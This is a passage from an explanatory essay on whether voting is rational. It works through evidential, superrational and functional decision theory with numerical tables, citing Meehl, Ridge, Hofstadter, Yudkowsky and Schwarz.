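The reply shows that a vote can carry some information, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose our original voter thinks of herself as a typical member of her side, picked at random from its 500,000 supporters. She expects a proportion t of them to vote, with an uncertainty of s (the standard deviation of her estimate). Her expectation of their turnout will then be higher if she votes than if she abstains by

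s² ÷ t(1 − t).

If she were certain about turnout, s would be zero and she would learn nothing from her own vote. In the table, t is set at 80 percent and a vote has the same values as before, a twentieth of a cent to her and $500 to the public.

| Her uncertainty about her side's turnout | Rise in turnout her vote signals | Extra votes | Worth to her | Worth to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
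| 8 points | 4 points | 20,000 | $10 | $10 million |
| 2 points | 0.25 points | 1,250 | 63 cents | $625,000 |
| 0.5 points | 0.016 points | 78 | 4 cents | $39,000 |

Voting is worth the effort for a selfish voter only if her estimate of turnout could easily be off by eight points in either direction. Anyone who has seen the figures for the last few elections probably knows more than that, so the polls objection succeeds in her case. It fails for the public-minded voter, because even half a point of uncertainty makes her vote a sign of something worth thousands of times the effort of voting.

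These figures overstate how much our voter can learn from her own vote, because she knows more about herself than which side she supports. If she has voted in every election since she was eighteen, she learns little from voting again. A related argument, the "tickle defence", holds that a person can feel her own motives before she acts. Once she notices how keen she is to vote, she has already learned whatever she can about people like her, and voting adds nothing. The argument is persuasive for people who are sure of their motives. It is less persuasive for someone who is still wavering on the morning of the election, because she doesn't yet know what her reasons will lead her to do.

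### Bad news about the other side

The table also leaves out the opposing party. A plan for higher taxes on the rich, fine weather or a close race might bring both our voter and her opponents to the polls. If her vote signalled as many extra votes against her candidate as for him, only its tiny causal effect would be left. Fuller accepts that this could happen but thinks the extra votes on each side are unlikely to cancel exactly.

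That is probably true, but even partial cancellation greatly weakens the selfish case. If nine-tenths of the good news cancels, her vote has to signal 200,000 extra votes on her own side to leave a net gain of 20,000, which means a 40-point rise in turnout.

The public-minded voter has a different problem. She needs only a very small net effect, but it has to favour her side. If whatever gets her to vote works slightly better on her opponents, her voting is bad news, and the evidential theory implies that she should stay at home. Fuller recognises that a member of a minority group might find that when she abstains, some of her own group do too, but so does a larger number of the other candidate's supporters. He says that she then ought to abstain. He also grants that it is hard to say whether growing partisan division makes a vote better or worse news overall. A safe-state voter who doesn't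 know which party's turnout her own decision tracks more closely can't tell whether the argument favours voting or abstaining.

### Voting for the worse candidate

If a vote matters as a sign, people might have reason to vote for the candidate they want to lose. Fuller describes an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random and finds that she has always backed the loser. Given her record, Daisy is more likely to win if the voter chooses Donald. Under the evidential theory, she should therefore vote for Donald if she wants Daisy to win.

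Fuller calls this odd but unsurprising in a theory that judges acts by what they are evidence of. He argues that most people's votes can't be bad signs for the side they support in this way. If one person in a group of ten always chooses the opposite of the other nine, each of those nine chooses the same as eight people and the opposite of only one.

An evidential theorist could add that the woman cast the votes in her record more or less at random, so the record tells her little about a vote she casts in order to exploit it. Like the student forcing her arm to stay in the water, she would spoil the evidence by trying to produce it. This reply handles many such cases, but not one in which the pattern holds even for people who know about it and act on it. In that case, evidential theory recommends helping Donald by one vote for the sake of good news about Daisy. A causal theorist will say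 that the New Jersey voter is making the same mistake less visibly, since she gives up two hours' pay for votes in other states that her own vote does not cause.

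## Choosing as one of many who reason alike

Public-minded and evidential voters both reason about a single act, the former about what it will cause and the latter about what it is a sign of. In *The Selfish Voter Paradox and the Thrown-Away Vote Argument*, Meehl (1977) argued that no reasoning about a single act could justify voting. Because one vote has a negligible chance of deciding a presidential election, he thought voting was irrational both for people who think only of themselves and for people who judge each act by its likely results. He concluded that a rational voter must be following a broader ethical principle.

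Meehl set four conditions on this principle. It must be *sociotropic*, meaning that it takes at least some account of other people's interests. It must be *axionomic*, meaning that it states a general rule about what people ought to do. It must be *collective-distributive*, meaning that it concerns a result people produce together but applies to each of them. And it must be *neutrofactual*, meaning that a person's reason for voting doesn't depend on whether her vote will affect the result. "Citizens should take part in choosing their government" would meet all four. Wikisum's *Meehl* describes the principle as "pseudo-Kantian" because it concerns what everyone ought to do, as Immanuel Kant's ethics does.

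Meehl was right about selfish voters but went too far in rejecting all reasoning from results. In a close race, our voter gives up $10 for an expected public benefit of $500, so she can see that voting is worthwhile without appealing to a shared principle. His argument is stronger in a safe state, where even a public-minded voter can expect to achieve almost nothing.

He used it to defend people who vote for hopeless candidates. The paper is a dialogue in which a "Flat Earth Vegetarian" tells a supporter of a "Standard Old Party" that if voting for his own party is throwing a vote away, so is voting for a major one, since neither vote will change the result. In *Voting for Less than the Best*, Ridge (2021) turns this into a dilemma: either people needn't vote in very large elections, or they should vote for whichever candidate they think best, whatever her chances. If people should act as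 they would want everyone to act, her poor chances are no reason not to vote for her, because she would win if everyone did.

Ridge adds that a more cautious rule, voting for the best candidate unless she has no realistic chance, may be self-defeating. If everyone adopts it, nobody can decide how to vote without first knowing how the others will vote.

But not everyone will follow the same rule. In 2016, Jill Stein of the Green Party won more votes in each of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin than the margin by which Hillary Clinton lost the state. If a Stein supporter asks what would happen if everyone voted as she does, she will imagine Stein winning the presidency. But if she considers only the people who actually think as she does, she will see that Clinton would win if they all switched to her.

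### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had the threat of nuclear war in mind when he wrote about cooperation in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He believed that players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, although the idea of rationality that economists and game theorists had developed implies they shouldn't. According to Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, Hofstadter chose not to argue over the word "rational" and called his own idea "superrationality".

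Suppose both prisoners in David Lewis's version of the dilemma know they are equally rational and face the same choice. Any argument that convinces one will convince the other, so either they both keep quiet and get $1 million each, or they both inform and get $1,000 each. Each should therefore keep quiet. Demski notes that Hofstadter relied on examples and never published a full theory, but the examples clearly imply that when players are in identical positions, each should reason as if she controlled the others' choices as well as her own.

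Hofstadter's claim is about rationality, whereas Meehl's is about ethics. A superrational prisoner keeps quiet to get the million, and needn't care what happens to the other prisoner. On Meehl's view, a selfish citizen who stays at home has reasoned correctly from her own interests but lacks an ethical principle. On Hofstadter's, she may have made a mistake even by selfish standards, because she and the people who reason like her could be better off if they all voted.

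The two views also differ about what to do when nobody else joins in. Meehl's voter still has her reason to vote, since it never depended on the result. A superrational prisoner has no reason to keep quiet if he knows that the other will inform regardless of the argument for silence.

### The whole group's vote

In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a later version of the idea. He and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which a person should choose as if she were determining the output of every process that reasons as she does. It belongs to a wider family called logical decision theory.

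In Yudkowsky's example, Kang and Kodos are running in an election with about 100,000 voters. Kodos won the last one by 50,833 votes to 50,220. A citizen is wondering whether to spend an hour researching the candidates and another driving to the polls. Under causal decision theory, she considers only the effect of her own vote, which almost certainly won't change the winner. Under logical decision theory, she treats her decision as settling what everyone who reasons like her will do, so she should weigh the hours the whole group would spend against the effect of all their votes.

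Suppose that she supports Kang, that his victory is worth $500 to her and that her two hours are worth $30. If nobody in her group votes, the result is equally likely to be any margin from a 5,000-vote win for Kodos to a 5,000-vote win for Kang. Her vote alone raises Kang's chance of winning by 1 in 10,000, which is worth five cents to her. If 1,000 Kang supporters will all reach the same decision, their votes raise it by ten percentage points, which is worth $50 to each of them, so they should vote. A group of 100 would gain only $5 each and should stay at home. The gain to each member equals the $30 value of their time when the group has 600 members.

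In the larger election, the selfish voter needs a group of 20,000. That is also the number of extra votes her own vote had to signal under evidential decision theory.

Yudkowsky thinks this is close to what people believe before they meet any decision theory. If a vote matters only when it is decisive, then nobody's vote makes a difference in an election won by three votes, but each person on the winning side is responsible for the whole result in an election won by one. That is a good reason to distinguish contributing to a result from deciding it. It doesn't refute causal decision theory, which is about what to do beforehand, not who deserves credit afterwards. Ridge favours an approach close to that of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defended voting by appeal to citizens' causal responsibility for the result. A causal theorist can accept that people share responsibility without supposing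 that they reason alike.

Yudkowsky expects evidential decision theory to give a weaker reason to vote than functional decision theory does. He compares an election to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million learns nothing about it from her choice, so on the evidential view she takes both boxes. Under functional decision theory she takes only one, because the being filled the boxes by predicting what her reasoning would lead her to choose. A voter has likewise seen how people like her voted in earlier elections, and may have heard a friend announce a vote that morning. She therefore learns less about their votes from her own, just as she did when she knew the polls. Under functional decision theory, this knowledge doesn't weaken her reason to vote, as long as the same reasoning lies behind her choice and theirs.

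That can be hard to accept. Suppose the rest of her group has already voted by post, and the number of their ballots is public before she leaves the house. On a strict reading of the theory, she should still go, even though she knows that staying home won't remove any of those ballots.

The theory doesn't imply that everyone should vote. Yudkowsky accepts that voting may be irrational if the election won't be close, if the candidates are very similar, or if too few people vote for similar reasons.

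### Who belongs to the group?

Very few voters have heard of logical decision theory. Yudkowsky leaves open whether someone who votes because of it belongs only to that tiny group, in which case she shouldn't bother voting until the theory is better known. Alternatively, he says, the theory may merely remove Downs's argument as a reason not to vote. Someone who had decided not to vote because of that argument could then go back to her ordinary reasons for voting, which she shares with a great many people.

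Many voters seem to reason roughly this way. Ridge observes that people who have to defend voting often ask what would happen if everyone stayed at home. A comment on *A Rationalist Argument for Voting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes elections as logical decision theory "in the wild", because in an electorate of millions there is a good chance that thousands of others reason as a given voter does. For the selfish voter in a million-vote election, thousands may not be enough to make voting worthwhile. If 5,000 people on her side reason as she does, their votes together are worth only $2.50 to her.

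It is also not enough for people to do the same thing if they do it for different reasons. One person may vote because of decision theory and another for fear of hell. If the first found a flaw in the theory and stayed home, the second would still vote.

Functional decision theory might persuade an economist to vote even though her colleagues all abstain because of Downs's argument. But they haven't heard of the theory and will stay at home, so she no longer reasons like the people she most resembled. Yudkowsky suggests that she can fall back on ordinary reasons for voting, but this helps only if other people's votes depend on those reasons too. People who would vote out of habit regardless of any argument aren't part of the group that reasons as she does.

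*The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* is a first-person account by a Swede who had never voted in a parliamentary election. When friends objected that democracy would collapse if everyone thought that way, the writer used to reply that almost nobody did. The writer changed position because the universe may be infinite, and may therefore contain whole civilisations of people with almost exactly the same mind. This argument is evidential, since the writer's decision to vote is evidence that these people vote too. It also enlarges the group of people who reason alike, but the people it adds vote on distant planets and can't affect the election in Sweden.

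Ethical principles have a similar difficulty, because one act can fall under many rules. *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, doesn't discuss voting but gives a clear example. A left-wing restaurant owner called Levi fires his head waiter for being homophobic. He could be following the rule that bosses should fire people they disagree with politically, which would halve everyone's job opportunities if everyone adopted it. But he could also be following the rule that bosses should fire homophobes, which he would be happy for everyone to adopt.

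The essay's tentative solution is that Levi should imagine everyone choosing rules the way he chose his. Right-wing bosses would then find equally respectable reasons to fire left-wing staff. Likewise, a voter might propose a rule that excuses only people with a long walk to the polls, but if all citizens chose exemptions to suit themselves, hardly anyone would vote. This is a sensible test for a moral rule, but our voter can't use it to work out how many people belong to her group under functional decision theory, because that depends on how other people actually reason, not on how they ought to.

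### Opponents who reason alike

Opponents can cancel a group's votes, just as they can cancel the good news in a single vote. A group of 100,000 people who favour her candidate by 60% to 40% would give her the net 20,000 votes she needs.

Yudkowsky suggests that whether to vote and whom to vote for may be separate decisions, and that more people reason like a given voter about the first than about the second. If so, the larger group probably includes many of that voter's opponents, and its size is a poor guide to how much it can affect the result. But the decisions aren't always separate. Someone who asks whether she likes a candidate enough to go out in the rain is considering both, and her answer probably has more in common with her allies' answers than with her opponents'.

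If everyone on both sides reasoned alike and wanted the better candidate to win, they wouldn't all vote. Suppose that 51 percent of a million citizens support the better candidate, and that voting costs each person $10. If each citizen votes with a probability of 1 in 25, about 40,000 people will vote, and the better candidate will still win more than 99.99 percent of the time. The total cost will be about $400,000 instead of $10 million. They would need a higher turnout if the race might be closer, but superrationality is an argument for enough people voting to get the right result, which may be far fewer than everyone.

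### Costs and benefits grow together

One commenter on *A Rationalist Argument for Voting* imagines a million sensible people who prefer party A. Each would gain 1,000 units of value if A won and lose 1 unit by making the effort to vote. The number of votes for a fringe party is equally likely to be anything from zero to a million, so one more vote for A raises its chance of winning by one in a million. That vote is worth only 0.001 units to the person who casts it, but 1,000 units to the million people together. If they all stay at home to save one unit each, they are all much worse off than if they had all voted.

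Another commenter worries that this counts the same benefit many times. People who say it would be much better for A to win often mean better for *everyone*, not that they expect a large private gain. In our voter's election, victory is worth $500 million to the public. If 20,000 public-minded people each want it for that reason, it is still worth $500 million, not $10 trillion.

This changes what a larger group can achieve. In the table, everyone in the group supports the same candidate, and each extra vote raises that candidate's chance of winning by the same amount.

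| People who decide alike | Total cost of voting | Gain to the group, if each counts only her own $500 | Gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | A twentieth of a cent | $500 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $500,000 |
| 20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $50 million |

When selfish people decide alike, a group ten times as large casts ten times as many votes, and each vote benefits ten times as many members. The group's gain is a hundred times as large, while its costs are only ten times as large. Public-minded people already count the benefit to everyone when they consider a single vote. Ten times as many votes bring ten times the benefit at ten times the cost, so the gain is fifty times the cost whether one person votes or 100,000 do. Reasoning alike therefore doesn't change whether voting is worthwhile for them.

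The discussion on LessWrong includes an exception for cases where extra votes don't all add equally to the chance of winning. If our voter's side is certain to be between 5,000 and 6,000 votes behind without her group, her vote alone can't change the result, but a group of 10,000 would win the election. Someone who is very uncertain about the margin can usually ignore this exception.

Reasoning alike could also matter to public-minded people whose votes have unequal value, such as the New Jersey voter and her allies in swing states. Suppose that 1,000 public-minded Americans decide alike, and 100 of them live in swing states, where a vote is worth $8,250 to the public. If they all vote, the benefit is $825,000 and the cost is $10,000, which is far better than if they all stay at home. But the rule "vote only in a swing state" would be better still, because it brings the same benefit for $1,000.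 The New Jersey voter should follow that rule and stay at home, unless her group can't make the decision depend on where each member lives.

There may be a case for voting less selectively. *A Rationalist Argument for Voting* proposes that voting is a group skill that needs practice. People who vote only when they notice an election is important may miss one on which humanity's survival depends. This is a causal argument for voting regularly, and it could apply in New Jersey, but it rests on guesses about how often such elections occur and how much practice helps.

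### Supposing that the theory gives a different answer

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises functional decision theory in general, without discussing elections. A voter who follows the theory asks what would happen if it recommended staying at home in her situation, rather than what would happen if she stayed at home. If the theory actually recommends voting, she is supposing something mathematically impossible, much like supposing that 7 plus 5 is 13.

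Mathematicians start from false assumptions to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Reasoning this way would imply that her candidate both wins and loses. Schwarz says there are no good models of any other way to suppose the impossible, and that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat this as the main open question.

This is a practical problem for voters because, to count our voter's group, we have to know whose decisions to change along with hers in the imagined case. An exact copy of her would count, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that no two voters reason in exactly the same way, and that logical decision theorists haven't agreed on how to treat voters who reason similarly.

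Schwarz also asks whether someone who supposes a different answer to one problem may hold the answers to other problems fixed. If so, the New Jersey voter can imagine staying at home while her allies in Pennsylvania still vote, and she has no reason to vote. Otherwise, she should vote in New Jersey because voting does good in Pennsylvania, and Schwarz considers that kind of recommendation a fault in the theory.

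He also describes a stranger case, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under the theory he should have children. Voting is less strange, since the election is still undecided when the voter chooses, but she too would be going to trouble for the sake of choices that hers doesn't affect.

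Schwarz grants that selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory, but he doesn't think this makes its recommendations right. He thinks people can also be brought to cooperate by caring about each other. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose the woman cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if the woman also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse, and she can work this out without considering whether they think alike.

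A voter who cares about other people can use causal decision theory in the same way, without knowing how many others reason as she does. She will vote in a close race but stay home in New Jersey if only the presidency is at stake.
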